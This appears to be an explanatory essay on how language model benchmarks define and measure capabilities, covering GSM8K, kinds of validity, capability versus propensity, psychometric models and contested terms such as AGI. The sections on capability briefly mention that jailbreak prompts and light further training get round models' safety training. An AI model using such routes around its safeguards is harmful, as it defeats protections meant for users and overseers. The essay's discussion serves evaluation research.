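# Defining the Capabilities That Language Model Evaluations Measure

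## Benchmarks, constructs and validity

A language model is a machine learning system trained to predict the next word in a text. With enough text and enough parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), such systems can also answer questions, summarise documents and write code. Developers, buyers and regulators want to know how well a given model does these things and whether it behaves badly. They usually test this with a benchmark, a fixed set of test items with a rule for scoring the answers. The word comes from land surveying, where a bench mark was a groove in a surface that gave surveyors a reference point for measuring heights (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, 2025).

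Benchmark scores are named after abilities and behaviours, such as reasoning, coding, toxicity or stereotyping. Several of these words have competing definitions, and a definition that suits one user of a model may not suit another. Researchers often report a score as though it were the ability itself, which makes these differences easy to overlook. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, points out that users and policymakers want to know whether a system can do mathematics, since that determines whether it can file their taxes or teach their children. They have little interest in any particular mathematics test. Inferring the ability from the score requires an argument, and most of the vocabulary for that argument comes from psychology and the social sciences.

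### GSM8K, taken apart

GSM8K is a useful example because it is simple and very widely used. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI introduced it in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021). It contains about 8,500 grade-school word problems written by people, 7,500 for training and 1,000 for testing. Each takes between two and eight steps of basic arithmetic, and a bright middle-school pupil should be able to solve them all. In one problem, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies, and 16 people share them equally. That makes 96 cookies, so each person gets 6. The scorer checks only the final answer, not the working.

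Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, divide GSM8K into a phenomenon, a task and a metric. The phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning. The task is answering grade-school word problems with a short free response. The metric is exact match, which counts an answer as correct if it is identical to the one in the key.

Something can go wrong at each join. Take the metric first. Cobbe and colleagues noted that some solutions reach the right number by flawed reasoning, and exact match gives these full credit. The opposite error occurs too. One of the three sample problems in their own paper has a wrong answer: Tina buys 36 sodas, three guests drink three each, two drink four each and one drinks five. That makes 22, which leaves 14. The printed solution adds a stray 3 and arrives at 11, so a model that reasoned correctly would lose the point. (The team estimated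 that fewer than 2 percent of the problems contain errors that break them.)

The link between task and phenomenon is even weaker. According to its creators, GSM8K is difficult because models must both interpret the question and reason through the steps. The models of 2021 also made frequent arithmetic mistakes, so the team gave them a calculator to reduce these errors. A low score could therefore result from poor reading or poor calculation, and a high score from memory if the test problems or close copies of them were in the model's training data (contamination). Bean and colleagues think contamination has probably happened, because models have done markedly worse on fresh problems of the same kind. They conclude that GSM8K is a generally valid measure of performance on grade-school maths questions, but that its meaning becomes unclear when readers extend "math problems" to "logical reasoning".

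### Constructs and how to measure them

Social scientists would call mathematical reasoning a construct, a property that people cannot observe directly and must infer from behaviour. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) brought this vocabulary to research on algorithmic fairness, using socioeconomic status as an example. Income is easy to record and related to status, but an artist with a fortune and a small income has a higher status than the income alone would suggest. *ECBD* (Liu, Blodgett and colleagues, 2024), a framework that adapts the design of school tests to benchmarks, treats model capabilities as constructs too. It uses "capability" broadly enough to include toxicity and stereotyping as well as reasoning.

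Operationalisation turns a definition into concrete items, annotation rules and scores. The four-level scheme that political scientists use to get from a broad idea to a number has a separate step for writing the definition. Every operationalisation rests on assumptions. Even measuring height requires deciding whether shoes count, and sitting height may matter more than standing height for someone who uses a wheelchair. The assumptions are bigger and harder to check when measuring a construct.

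Construct validity is the extent to which evidence supports reading a score as a measure of the construct it is named after. Jacobs and Wallach stress that it is a matter of degree. It also depends on what someone wants to conclude from the score. Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement to Meaning*, imagine a system that solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. Its success is reasonable evidence that it can answer linear algebra questions from a textbook, which anyone can check directly. It is much weaker evidence that the system reasons like a human expert, because human reasoning also includes common sense and adaptability, and Olympiad problems reveal little about those.

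The evidence comes in several kinds, and each has a name:

- Face validity is plausibility at first sight. Word problems look like a test of mathematical reasoning. A formula that scored the same New York teacher 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next does not look like a measure of teaching.
- Content validity is coverage: the items take in the relevant parts of the construct and leave out everything else. GSM8K stops at early algebra, so it covers only a corner of mathematical reasoning.
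- Convergent validity is agreement with other measures of the same construct. Two good tests of mathematical reasoning should rank the same models in roughly the same order.
- Discriminant validity is the ability to tell apart constructs that ought to differ. If scores for reasoning rise and fall with scores for memorisation, the reasoning test may be a memory test.
- Predictive validity is success at predicting related things that the test leaves out. Some US health systems used predicted costs to measure patients' need for care, and Black and white patients with similar predicted costs turned out to differ in health.
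- Ecological validity is relevance to real settings. A model may do well on medical exam questions and still be of little help to a doctor in practice.
- Consequential validity concerns what happens when people act on the scores. The European Union's AI Act refers to benchmarks in its rules for deciding which models pose systemic risk, and those models' developers take on extra duties. If the benchmark measures the wrong thing, the duties fall on the wrong models.

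Writers classify these kinds of validity differently. Jacobs and Wallach put nearly all of them under construct validity, as do Bean and colleagues. Salaudeen and colleagues keep content, predictive and consequential validity separate from it, partly to allow for tests that are useful but not well understood. They follow the psychometricians Lissitz and Samuelsen, who argued in 2007 for judging a test by how well it serves its purpose. If Olympiad scores reliably predict scores in college linear algebra, a university can use them to make that prediction, whatever they measure. This approach seems right when someone can check the prediction later. It helps less with a concept like "toxicity", because people disagree about which outcome would show that the test was correct.

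### How often benchmark makers do this work

Bean and colleagues searched 46,114 papers from the proceedings of six leading conferences on machine learning and natural language processing, and kept the 2,189 whose title or abstract contained "benchmark" together with "LLM" or "language model". GPT-4o mini, a small language model, narrowed these to 522. Twenty-nine expert reviewers read the 522 and kept 445, each of which introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. The reviewers then answered a long list of questions about each paper. For 46 randomly chosen papers, two reviewers answered independently. Their agreement averaged a kappa of .524, where 0 is the agreement expected from random answers and 1 is perfect agreement.

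| What the reviewers found | Share | Agreement between reviewers (kappa) |
|---|---|---|
| The paper defines what it measures | 78.2% | .073 |
| The definition is contested | 47.8% of definitions | .317 |
| The phenomenon is a composite of sub-abilities | 61.2% | .378 |
| The paper gives evidence of construct validity | 53.4% | .305 |
| The paper uses uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results | 16.0% | not given |

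The first row's figure of 78.2 percent for papers that defined their phenomenon is uncertain. Two experts reading the same paper agreed on whether it gave a definition only 54 percent of the time, slightly more often than two coin tosses would match. Perhaps the papers often contain something that a generous reader would accept as a definition and a strict one would not.

"Contested" was likewise the reviewers' judgement. They marked a phenomenon as contested if it had many possible definitions or no clear one, as with "harmlessness" in benchmarks of alignment (roughly, whether a model behaves as people intend). The 47.8 percent covers only papers that offered a definition. In the raw tally, which isn't limited to those papers, contested phenomena outnumber widely agreed ones by 225 to 203. Both figures are imprecise, given a kappa of .317, but they would have to be very wrong for disputed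 definitions to be rare.

The standard for evidence of validity was also low. A paper could meet it if it used real-world tasks, or if its authors suggested that their design captured users' intentions better than earlier designs, yet nearly half the papers did not meet it. Fewer than one in ten used complete real-world tasks, and more than a quarter chose at least some of their items because the data were easy to get. Exact match, which has the weaknesses already seen in GSM8K, was at least part of the scoring in 81.3 percent of the papers.

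The reviewers, however, judged that the claims in the results matched the scope of the paper's definition in 435 cases and went beyond it in only 18. They agreed closely on this question (a kappa of .854). Benchmark makers therefore seldom claim more than their own definitions support. The weakness lies more in the choice of definition, and perhaps in how readers interpret the score outside the paper.

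The corpus ends in 2024 and consists of conference papers, so it misses the benchmarks that companies release without peer review. *Construct Validity of Coding Benchmarks for LLM-based Agentic Coding Tools* (Berndt, Ralph and colleagues, 2026) provides a small update. It covers nine coding benchmarks, collected in October 2026 from the developers' reports on GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, then the newest leading models. One benchmark had too little documentation to analyse, two had an explicitly stated construct, and for the other six one of the researchers had to infer the construct from the tasks. For SWE-bench Pro, for example, the researcher inferred "software development capability", although the tasks consist of changing existing code in response to a description of an issue, and automated tests check the changes. Software development also includes designing systems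 and reviewing colleagues' code, and a high pass rate is not direct evidence of either ability.

Eight benchmarks are too few to show a trend, and the result can be compared only loosely with the 78.2 percent because the two teams asked somewhat different questions. Still, some of the most prominent claims about current models rest on these tests. Official guidance is also at an early stage. In January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issued a call for comments, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which describes consistent practices for valid AI evaluation as "only beginning to emerge".

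### What the scores themselves reveal

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) examined benchmark results rather than what benchmark makers wrote. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 17 of capabilities such as reasoning and knowledge and 39 of safety properties such as bias and refusal. They grouped the benchmarks by the concept each was supposed to measure and compared how they ranked the models. If the benchmarks measure those concepts, those that share a concept should rank the models similarly (convergence), and those with different concepts should agree less (discrimination).

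Neither expectation held up well. Safety benchmarks for the same concept often agreed only weakly. Capability benchmarks often ranked models as similarly across different concepts as within one, so a model's place on a "reasoning" benchmark was hard to tell apart from its place on a "knowledge" benchmark. Accuracy on BBQ, a benchmark of social bias, tracked the reasoning benchmarks more closely than the other bias benchmarks. This matters because BBQ accuracy is often the only measure of bias that companies report for a new commercial model.

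The researchers assigned the concept labels themselves, and some of the labels are broad, which could account for part of the weak agreement. Desai and colleagues also acknowledge a deeper difficulty. When two benchmarks of the same concept disagree, one may be a bad test, or both may be good tests of different things that share a name, because their makers had sound reasons to define the word differently. A correlation cannot show which explanation is right. That requires first deciding what the word should mean here and what evidence supports that choice.

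## What it means to say that a model has a capability

The claim that a model can reason depends on what "can" means as well as on what "reasoning" means. A model may solve a problem once in ten attempts, or only after a particular prompt, or only because the answer was in its training data. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (2024), the philosophers Harding and Sharadin propose a definition meant to decide such cases. Roughly, a model can do X when it would reliably succeed at X if it "tried". Philosophers have analysed human abilities in this conditional form since the early twentieth century. The main difficulty in applying it to a model is saying what "trying" could mean.

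### Reliability, competence and coincidence

Harding and Sharadin's running example is Kevin, who may or may not be able to tell Ming dynasty vases from forgeries. One vase would be a poor test because he could guess right, so he has to succeed reliably across a range of vases. Reliability matters even more for models, since a program that picks every word at random has some chance of producing any correct answer, and nobody would credit it with abilities. How much reliability is enough depends on the capability, and with hate speech, one success may already be a concern.

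Kevin may also have the skill but fail because the light is bad or he is distracted. Cognitive scientists distinguish competence, the underlying ability, from performance, the behaviour on a particular occasion. Language models' performance varies a great deal with the circumstances. Worked examples in the prompt and instructions to write out intermediate steps both raise scores on many tasks. "Jailbreak" prompts get a model to give answers it normally refuses to give. None of these prompts changes the model's parameters, so a definition should allow the capability to stay the same too.

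Finally, Kevin might be reliable by coincidence. Perhaps he has seen all these vases before and memorised their labels, or he sorts them by condition and the forgeries happen to be the shabby ones. Harding and Sharadin cite a 2019 case in which BERT, an early language model, scored well on tests of whether one sentence follows from another, largely because its answers fitted simple rules, such as answering yes whenever the two sentences share enough words. Its performance dropped on examples designed so that those rules would give the wrong answer.

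They suggest that machine learning practitioners mostly use a simpler definition, in which a model can do X if there are some conditions under which it reliably does X. This definition requires reliability and allows for competence without performance, but it doesn't exclude success by coincidence, which is the reason for including "trying".

### What "trying" means for a model

On Harding and Sharadin's definition, a model can do X if there is some set of background conditions in which it reliably succeeds at X when it tries to. "Tries" here means only that the model's output is best explained as directed at X, so the definition does not assume that models have a will.

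They also offer a behavioural test for whether an output is an attempt at X. It counts as one if it changes when the input is altered in ways that matter to X, and stays the same when the input is altered in ways that do not. Suppose a model answers 57 to "What is 23 + 34?" If it is adding, then replacing 23 with 24 should change the answer, and rewording the question as "What is the sum of 23 and 34?" should not. Now suppose the prompt begins with an instruction to output 57 whatever the question. The answer is still correct, but the model is not adding, because the answer no longer changes with the numbers. If the instruction is instead to output a random number between 50 and 60, the model may answer 57 by chance, but it is not adding then either, and rewording the question will probably change the answer.

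A model can try to do a task and fail. For example, a model that never carried when adding would get many sums wrong, but it would still count as trying to add, because its answers would depend on the numbers and not on the wording.

To evaluate a capability on this account, a researcher first fixes a test for whether the model is trying, then runs many questions under several sets of conditions and discards the outputs that fail the test. The model has the capability if, under at least one set of conditions, it reliably succeeds in the remaining outputs, though the evidence is weak if very few remain.

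The behavioural test has gaps. Taken literally, it fails when someone replaces 23 + 34 with 24 + 33, because the numbers change but a perfect adder still answers 57. The tester has to choose changes that alter the correct answer. Harding and Sharadin themselves mention tasks such as translation, where almost any change to the input matters, so the tester has nothing irrelevant to vary. The test also cannot separate two capabilities that always produce the same behaviour, such as "genuine" understanding of language and sensitivity to which words occur together. For those cases, they would look inside the model.

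A harder objection concerns a model whose safety training works perfectly, so that it never attempts hate speech under any prompt. It may still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, but most people would say the training had removed the ability. Philosophers have discussed the same problem in people who would succeed at something if they tried but are unable to try. Harding and Sharadin can adopt a known repair, which adds the requirement that some action leading to X be practically available to the model, meaning that the model has a reasonable probability of producing it. The definition then matches ordinary usage, but whether a model "can" do X now depends partly on how likely it is to produce such an action.

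### Background conditions, and who is able to do what

Harding and Sharadin identify a language model with its architecture and parameters. In effect, it is a function that takes a list of tokens (words or pieces of words) and returns a score for every possible next token. They treat everything else as background conditions: the software that splits text into tokens, the rule for picking a token from the scores, the prompt, any hidden developer instructions, and filters that block certain outputs. They regard this boundary as a convention. It makes sense to count a component as part of the model if it stays fixed in every evaluation, and a system that chains many model calls together is better treated as a new model.

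*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) turns this into a checklist for describing evaluations. One part identifies the system by name, version and, where possible, architecture. Another records the access method, tools, token limits, hardware and temperature, which controls how random the choice of tokens is.

Showing that a model has a capability is easier than showing that it lacks one, because success under one favourable set of conditions is enough. A model that fails with one prompt might still succeed with another. The definition also affects comparisons between models. HELM, a large evaluation project, deliberately gave all models the same prompts. Harding and Sharadin would instead look for the conditions in which each model does best, because a shared prompt may handicap one model more than another.

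"The model can do X" and "a user can do X with the model" are different claims. A model that cannot write malware by itself may still enable an inexperienced programmer to write some. Conversely, a perfect content filter would prevent users from getting hate speech from a product, though the underlying model could still produce it. What users can do also depends on their access, since someone using a chatbot on a website can usually change only the prompt, whereas someone who has the parameters can change everything. Harding and Sharadin leave the user's abilities for other work, and Carro and colleagues exclude studies of a system's effects on people from capability evaluation. Measuring those effects requires trials with actual users.

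### Three test cases

The GSM8K problem in which 16 people share Beth's 96 cookies shows what the definition adds. Suppose a model gives the correct answer, 6, by luck. A larger sample of questions will identify most models that are guessing, because the chance of guessing ten four-option questions correctly in a row is less than one in a million. For a single question, an evaluator can change the 16 people to 12. The correct answer is then 8, and a model that guessed the first time would need to be lucky again to get it right.

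A memorised answer is more misleading because it can be perfectly reliable. If the model still answers 6 for 12 people, recall better explains its original answer, and the evaluator should discard that answer. But whether the model has an ability depends on the setting. Harding and Sharadin allow that Kevin could work happily for an auctioneer who only shows him vases he has already seen. He has an ability specific to that job but lacks the general one. A model with memorised answers is in the same position wherever no new questions come up, which is rare outside benchmarks.

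Suppose the model answers "six each" and the scorer accepts only the numeral. The model did the arithmetic, but its answer is marked wrong. Harding and Sharadin cite a 2023 study in which GPT-4 seemed to get worse at a coding task between updates, when it had only changed how it formatted its code. If a token limit cut the answer off before the final number, the background conditions would be at fault, and the evaluator should try a longer limit. But for a company whose software reads only bare numerals, answering "six each" is a real failure. That company needs a narrower capability, solving word problems in a fixed format, which the model may lack.

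### Capability and propensity

Developers often train models further on people's preferences between outputs, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Models then produce hate speech far less often because they try to less often, but Harding and Sharadin give several reasons to think that the models still can. The method changes the parameters much less than earlier training does, a small amount of further training undoes its effect, and suitable prompts get around it.

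A model's propensity to do something is how often it does it, which is different from whether it can. Almost any language model can write a slur, if only by copying it from the prompt, so toxicity and stereotyping are usually propensities. Benchmark designers who list them as capabilities, as Liu and colleagues do, are using the word in its broad sense. Related abilities, such as recognising a toxic comment, are capabilities in the narrow sense too.

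To find out whether a model can do something, an evaluator looks for the most favourable conditions, whereas measuring what it tends to do requires a realistic mix of the conditions in which it is actually used. A toxicity rate from adversarial prompts shows how easily an attacker can get toxic text out of a model, but is little help in predicting what an ordinary customer will see.

Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, count stereotyping and toxicity among propensities and propose a mathematical model for measuring propensities in general. They start from the standard model of capability in psychometrics, the science of psychological testing. It gives the probability that a test-taker with ability $\theta$ answers an item correctly:

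$$P(\text{correct}) = \sigma(a(\theta - b)), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here $b$ is the item's difficulty and $a$ its discrimination, which sets how steeply the probability rises around that difficulty. More ability always helps. With a propensity, both too much and too little can cause failure. Imagine a choice between $10 for certain, a 50 percent chance of $30 and a 1 percent chance of $500. The middle option has the highest expected value, at $15. A very cautious model takes the $10 and a reckless one goes for the $500. Success requires a level of risk aversion within a band from $b_l$ to $b_u$, so the formula multiplies a rising curve by a falling one:

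$$P(\text{correct}) = A\,\sigma(a(\theta - b_l))\,\sigma(a(b_u - \theta))$$

The constant $A$ makes the probability 1 in the middle of the band, and adjusting the slope keeps it near 0.5 at the edges. If the upper limit goes to infinity, the falling curve disappears, leaving the capability model.

The team tested twelve language models on four propensities: preferring red to blue, avoiding risk, introversion, and answering questions beyond one's knowledge. Each propensity had its own set of about 250 multiple-choice questions, which were easy so that lack of ability would rarely cause a wrong answer. Instructions pushed the models towards one side or the other of each propensity at seven strengths. For most combinations of model and propensity, the measured level followed the instructed level with a correlation of at least 0.9. Exceptions included a Nemotron model whose introversion hardly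 responded to the instructions (a correlation of 0.12).

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues then trained classifiers to predict which questions a model would get right, with and without information about propensities. They scored the predictions by AUROC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Across six existing benchmarks not designed around a propensity, adding this information raised AUROC on a benchmark left out of training by an average of 0.019 (p = 0.0068), and predictions improved for ten of the twelve models. When the training data included questions from the same benchmarks, the gain was 0.0015, which is indistinguishable from zero.

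These improvements are small, and the experiments included neither toxicity nor stereotyping. Whether a band suits toxicity is also debatable. Less toxicity seems better in most settings, but a model that avoids all offensive language will be of little use to a content moderator or a translator of crime novels. Separating the two quantities is still useful because it suggests why BBQ accuracy tracked the reasoning benchmarks in Desai and colleagues' results. A model may need reading and reasoning ability to answer BBQ's questions correctly, whatever its tendency to stereotype.

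### A score already assumes a theory

In *Position*, a paper at the machine learning conference ICML, Jo and Wilson (2026) argue that anyone who treats a score as evidence of capability already has a theory of what capability is, usually without stating it. They describe several theories from psychology and education, three of which cover most of what evaluators do.

The average score corresponds to classical test theory. The observed result on item $i$ is a true score plus random error, and capability is the mean of the true scores:

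$$\phi_i = \theta_i + \varepsilon_i, \qquad \theta = \text{mean of the } \theta_i$$

Every item counts equally. Item response theory uses the rising curve from the previous section, so that capability is a position on a hidden scale and items differ in difficulty and discrimination. Skill mastery models (cognitive diagnostic models) replace the single number with a list of skills that the model has or lacks. The problem 3 + 4 − 1, for instance, requires addition and subtraction. In the strict version, the probability of a correct answer is

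$$P(\text{correct}) = \begin{cases} 1 - s_i & \text{if the model has every skill that item } i \text{ requires} \\ g_i & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $s_i$ is the chance of a slip and $g_i$ the chance of a lucky guess. A more lenient version requires only one of the listed skills, which suits problems with several routes to the answer.

A small example shows how far the theories can diverge. Take two items, both of difficulty 0, with discriminations of 2 and 0.5. Model A solves only the first and model B only the second, so both average 50 percent. Under item response theory, the probability of A's answers is $\sigma(2\theta)\,(1-\sigma(0.5\theta))$. The maximum-likelihood estimate is the ability that makes this probability as large as possible. Setting the derivative of its logarithm to zero gives

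$$2\,(1 - \sigma(2\theta)) = 0.5\,\sigma(0.5\theta)$$

Both sides are about 0.30 when $\theta$ is about 0.86. For B the signs reverse, and the estimate is about −0.86. The first item separates strong models from weak ones sharply, so solving it is good evidence of high ability, while failing the second item is only weak evidence of low ability. If the first item requires only addition and the second only subtraction, and slips and guesses are rare, we can also describe each model by which of the two skills it has mastered.

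| Theory | What capability is | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | Share of items solved | 50% | 50% |
| Item response theory | Position on one hidden scale | about +0.86 | about −0.86 |
| Skill mastery | A list of skills | Can add, cannot subtract | Can subtract, cannot add |

Two items are too few for a real estimate, and the discriminations must themselves be estimated, normally from other models' answers. But we could not choose between the rows by collecting more data. A is "more capable" than B only if performance on both items depends on a single ability.

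Jo and Wilson tried these theories on seven small open models, with 1 to 7 billion parameters, and eight tasks, such as choosing a rhyming word or spotting a sarcastic sentence. Average scores and item response theory mostly ranked the models alike, but they sometimes differed on how good a model was. One Qwen model had the same accuracy on two tasks but a lower ability estimate on the sarcasm task, because the other task's items were harder. The results differed most clearly on social reasoning. The plain skill model could explain poor film recommendations only by a lower estimate of the language model's social reasoning. When the researchers analyzed the same answers using a network of related skills that included world knowledge, they attributed much of the poor performance to world knowledge instead, and the estimates of social reasoning rose markedly.

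They also tested the assumption that errors are random. Each question appeared in 20 versions with different wording or layout. Accuracy on the original version differed from the average over the new versions by up to 15 percentage points per task, in either direction. Accuracy on individual questions typically deviated from its average by 10 to 50 points. On a task about causal judgement, two smaller models outscored larger ones from the same families on the original wording, but the order reversed on the reworded versions. In a smaller test with GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, the gaps were 0 to 8 points on film recommendations and somewhat larger on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. All these models are now old, and the effect may be different in current ones.

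Jo and Wilson average over prompt wordings, while Harding and Sharadin's definition implies that the evaluator should look for the wording that works best. A model that scores 80 percent with one prompt and 50 percent with most others is therefore mediocre by Jo and Wilson's standard but highly capable by Harding and Sharadin's. The best score seems the right measure for a regulator worried about misuse, because attackers will search for good prompts. A company whose customers type whatever comes to mind should care more about the average.

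Jo and Wilson accept that developers may use a score only as a quick, standard number to help them improve their systems, or may care more about how well it predicts real-world results than about how to interpret it. But they argue that such scores soon appear in claims about progress or safety, and that readers then need to know what a higher score was supposed to mean.

### When the hidden ability looks like model size

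Researchers can also use test scores to identify possible capabilities. In factor modeling, they assume that a few hidden quantities, called factors, produce the scores on many tests. The model is $x = Lf + e$, where $x$ holds a language model's test scores, $f$ its factors, $L$ the weight of each factor on each test, and $e$ the errors. Ilić and Gignac (2024) found one factor behind all the benchmarks they examined and named it "artificial general ability", after the general factor in human intelligence research.

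Kearns doubts that this factor is an ability. He analysed 4,395 models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult language and logic problems. The main factor in an ordinary factor model accounted for 72 percent of the variance the tasks shared. The logarithm of a model's parameter count explained nearly half of the variation in that factor (R² = 0.474), even though the factor model was fitted without data on size. Kearns concludes that the factor is largely a stand-in for scale.

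His alternative, the structured capabilities model, includes size. Size influences the capabilities, and the capabilities influence the scores along an S-shaped curve, with an allowance for measurement error. This yields three sizeable factors instead of one dominant one, and they account for 41, 36 and 14 percent of the shared variance. The factors group the tasks plausibly. One covers counting and simple parsing, another covers tasks that require sensitivity to meaning, such as those involving sarcasm, and the third covers keeping track of things over many steps.

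The evidence for this remedy is mixed. Adding size improved the model on two statistical criteria that penalise complexity. But the new factors still correlate with size (R² = 0.379, 0.554 and 0.416), and using the S-shaped curve without the size term splits the main factor almost identically (41, 37 and 14 percent). Kearns's model predicted scores on left-out tasks with a lower average error than a rival method (1.156 against 1.473), but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.637).

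The argument against a general ability also has a gap. Larger models may be more able, in which case a real ability would correlate with size too. Similarly, children's vocabulary grows with age, and a vocabulary test still measures vocabulary. Kearns does show that high weights on many tests are not enough to justify giving a factor a name like "general ability".

### Does the construct have to exist?

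The question underlying these disputes is whether a word like "reasoning" has to refer to something inside the model. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (Freiesleben, 2026) compares three answers from the philosophy of psychology.

The most demanding account is the psychologist Denny Borsboom's causal one, on which a test is a valid measure of reasoning only if reasoning exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. This explains why memorised answers don't count, since reasoning didn't cause them. The condition is hard to meet for language models. Researchers who study models' internal workings have found mechanisms for specific facts, concepts and operations, such as the location of Paris, the Golden Gate Bridge and addition, but Freiesleben sees no comparably firm link between internal structures and broad capabilities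 such as reasoning. He still thinks it goes too far to conclude that benchmarks don't measure capabilities at all, because talk of capabilities helps people describe and predict what models do.

On Samuel Messick and Michael Kane's inferential account, evaluators must justify a particular interpretation or use of a score, but nothing has to exist inside the model for that interpretation or use to be justified. The support can include background assumptions, related evidence and, for Messick, the consequences of using the test. Critics, including Borsboom, object that validity then covers so much that it is hard to say where anyone establishes it. Freiesleben adds that the account gives little help in working out what a complex construct means, and that Kane himself relied on networks of relations for theoretical constructs.

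In 1955, Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed that a construct gets its meaning from its relations to other constructs and to things people can observe. They called this network of relations a nomological (roughly, law-like) network. A researcher first writes down which abilities should rise and fall together and which should be independent, then builds tests for the narrow tasks involved and checks whether the scores show the predicted pattern. If they do not, either the tests or the network must change. Freiesleben, who applies the method to reasoning, prefers this account for language models. It makes no claim about hidden entities and requires researchers to spell out what they mean before they build a benchmark.

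Borsboom objects that relations rarely identify a single psychological construct, and that correlations are not enough, however strong. Freiesleben answers that psychologists' networks are sparse because they can seldom test the same people on many constructs, whereas researchers can give one model any number of tests. And if a causal structure exists, it should produce correlations, so a good network is at least a necessary condition for such a structure.

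That answer works less well when one factor raises all the scores at once, as model size seems to. Most abilities will then correlate, so correctly predicting that two of them will is weak evidence. A better test is whether scores for supposedly separate abilities vary separately, and in the benchmark results that Desai and colleagues examined, they often did not. Such a conflict between prediction and results could mean that the benchmarks are poor or that the network is wrong, and the data alone cannot show which. Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmarks first, because their design is still immature.

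A further worry is that the best-developed networks describe human minds. Freiesleben accepts that a network for language models may turn out different. He would still begin with the human one, because people who read that a model "reasons" will understand the word as they do when it describes a person. He also grants that researchers with different networks have different conceptions of reasoning. A network can therefore show exactly where two groups disagree about a word, but both groups' networks may fit the data.

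## Contested, vague and context-dependent definitions

Researchers can agree on everything a model has done and still disagree about whether it reasons. The word "reasons" may be ambiguous, vague, context-dependent or contested. People often confuse these problems, although each has a different remedy.

### Four sources of disagreement

An ambiguous word has several meanings. The philosopher William James described people arguing about whether a man who circles a tree goes round a squirrel on the trunk, when the squirrel keeps moving so that the tree stays between them. He does if "go round" means being north, east, south and west of the squirrel in turn, but not if it means being in front of it, to its right, behind it and to its left. Once people separate these meanings, they have nothing left to argue about. Chalmers, in *Verbal Disputes*, treats this as a classic dispute about words.

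A vague word has borderline cases. "Bald" has one relevant meaning, but no exact number of hairs separates bald people from the rest. Anyone who needs a boundary can set one, and its exact position usually matters little.

A context-dependent word keeps its meaning, but the standard for applying it changes with the context. Someone who is 190 centimetres is tall for an academic but not for a professional basketball player. Both statements are true, and naming the comparison group removes the apparent conflict.

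A contested word has rival definitions, each defended as the right one. *Essentially Contested Concepts* (Gallie, 1956) gives the example of a painting. People who disagree about whether the artist used oils or tempera know what the question means, but those who disagree about whether the painting is a work of art may agree on every fact about it. Specifying the context doesn't settle their dispute, because they are judging the same picture for the same purpose.

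### The dispute over general intelligence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, machine intelligence with the breadth of a human's. The term is vague, because no particular number of tasks makes an ability general. Its meaning also depends on context, because the human used for comparison may be an average adult or an expert. Even if people agreed on both points, they would still disagree about what counts as intelligence.

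In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) sorted prominent definitions of AGI by what they count as the achievement, then applied each group to the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks.

| What the definition counts | Does the claim hold? |
|---|---|
| Performance on tasks | Yes |
| Position in a classification of capabilities | No |
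| A profile of human cognitive abilities | No |
| Efficiency in learning new skills | No |
| Replacement of human labour | Undecided without evidence about jobs |
| Nothing (the term is unfit for yes-or-no verdicts) | No verdict |

The profile of abilities comes from a proposal with 33 authors, based on a theory of human intelligence. In the proposal's tests, models had a lot of knowledge but a severe weakness in storing long-term memories. François Chollet proposed the definition based on learning. His ARC-AGI puzzles are easy for people, but the best entry in a 2025 competition solved only 24 percent of the private set.

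The evidence behind these verdicts dates from 2024 and 2025, and newer systems may change some of them. Aguilera Briones chose and scored the definitions working alone, so the table illustrates the disagreement but doesn't show how common it is. A system that satisfied every definition would presumably end most of the practical dispute, but the choice of definition matters for systems that satisfy only some.

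### Gallie's conditions

Gallie wanted to explain how a dispute could be endless and still reasonable. He imagined a championship in a game like skittles, with no points and no judges, where the champions are the team that plays best. One team specialises in speed, another in direction, others in swerve or spin. Each team's supporters sincerely believe that theirs plays the game best, and they try to win over the undecided. At any moment one team has the largest and loudest following, but supporters of the other teams do not accept that this makes it the best.

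Gallie gave seven conditions for an essentially contested concept:

1. It is appraisive, meaning that it credits someone or something with a valued achievement.
2. The achievement is internally complex, as good bowling combines speed, direction and spin.
3. People can describe the achievement in rival ways by ranking its parts differently.
4. The achievement is open: circumstances may change what counts as achieving it, in ways nobody can predict.
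5. Each party knows that others contest its use of the concept and has some understanding of their criteria.
6. All parties accept the authority of an original exemplar, such as an admired early team whose play they all try to continue.
7. It is plausible that competition between the parties sustains or develops the exemplar's achievement as well as possible.

The first five conditions define the concept. Gallie added the last two to rule out cases of confusion in which the supporters use one name for two different things, fast bowling and straight bowling. He also noted that contested concepts tend to be ambiguous at first, because people have different descriptions in mind, and to remain vague, because nobody can foresee every proper use. A contested word may therefore need the remedies for ambiguity and vagueness, but they will not be enough.

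Gallie's best-known real example is democracy. It can mean mainly that a majority can choose and remove governments, that all citizens have an equal chance of reaching political office, or that citizens take an active part in politics at every level. Supporters of each view can appeal to the same long tradition of revolts and reforms against inequality. He was unsure whether democracy meets the seventh condition, because competition over the word might simply inflame existing conflicts. He admitted that none of his real examples fits all seven conditions perfectly.

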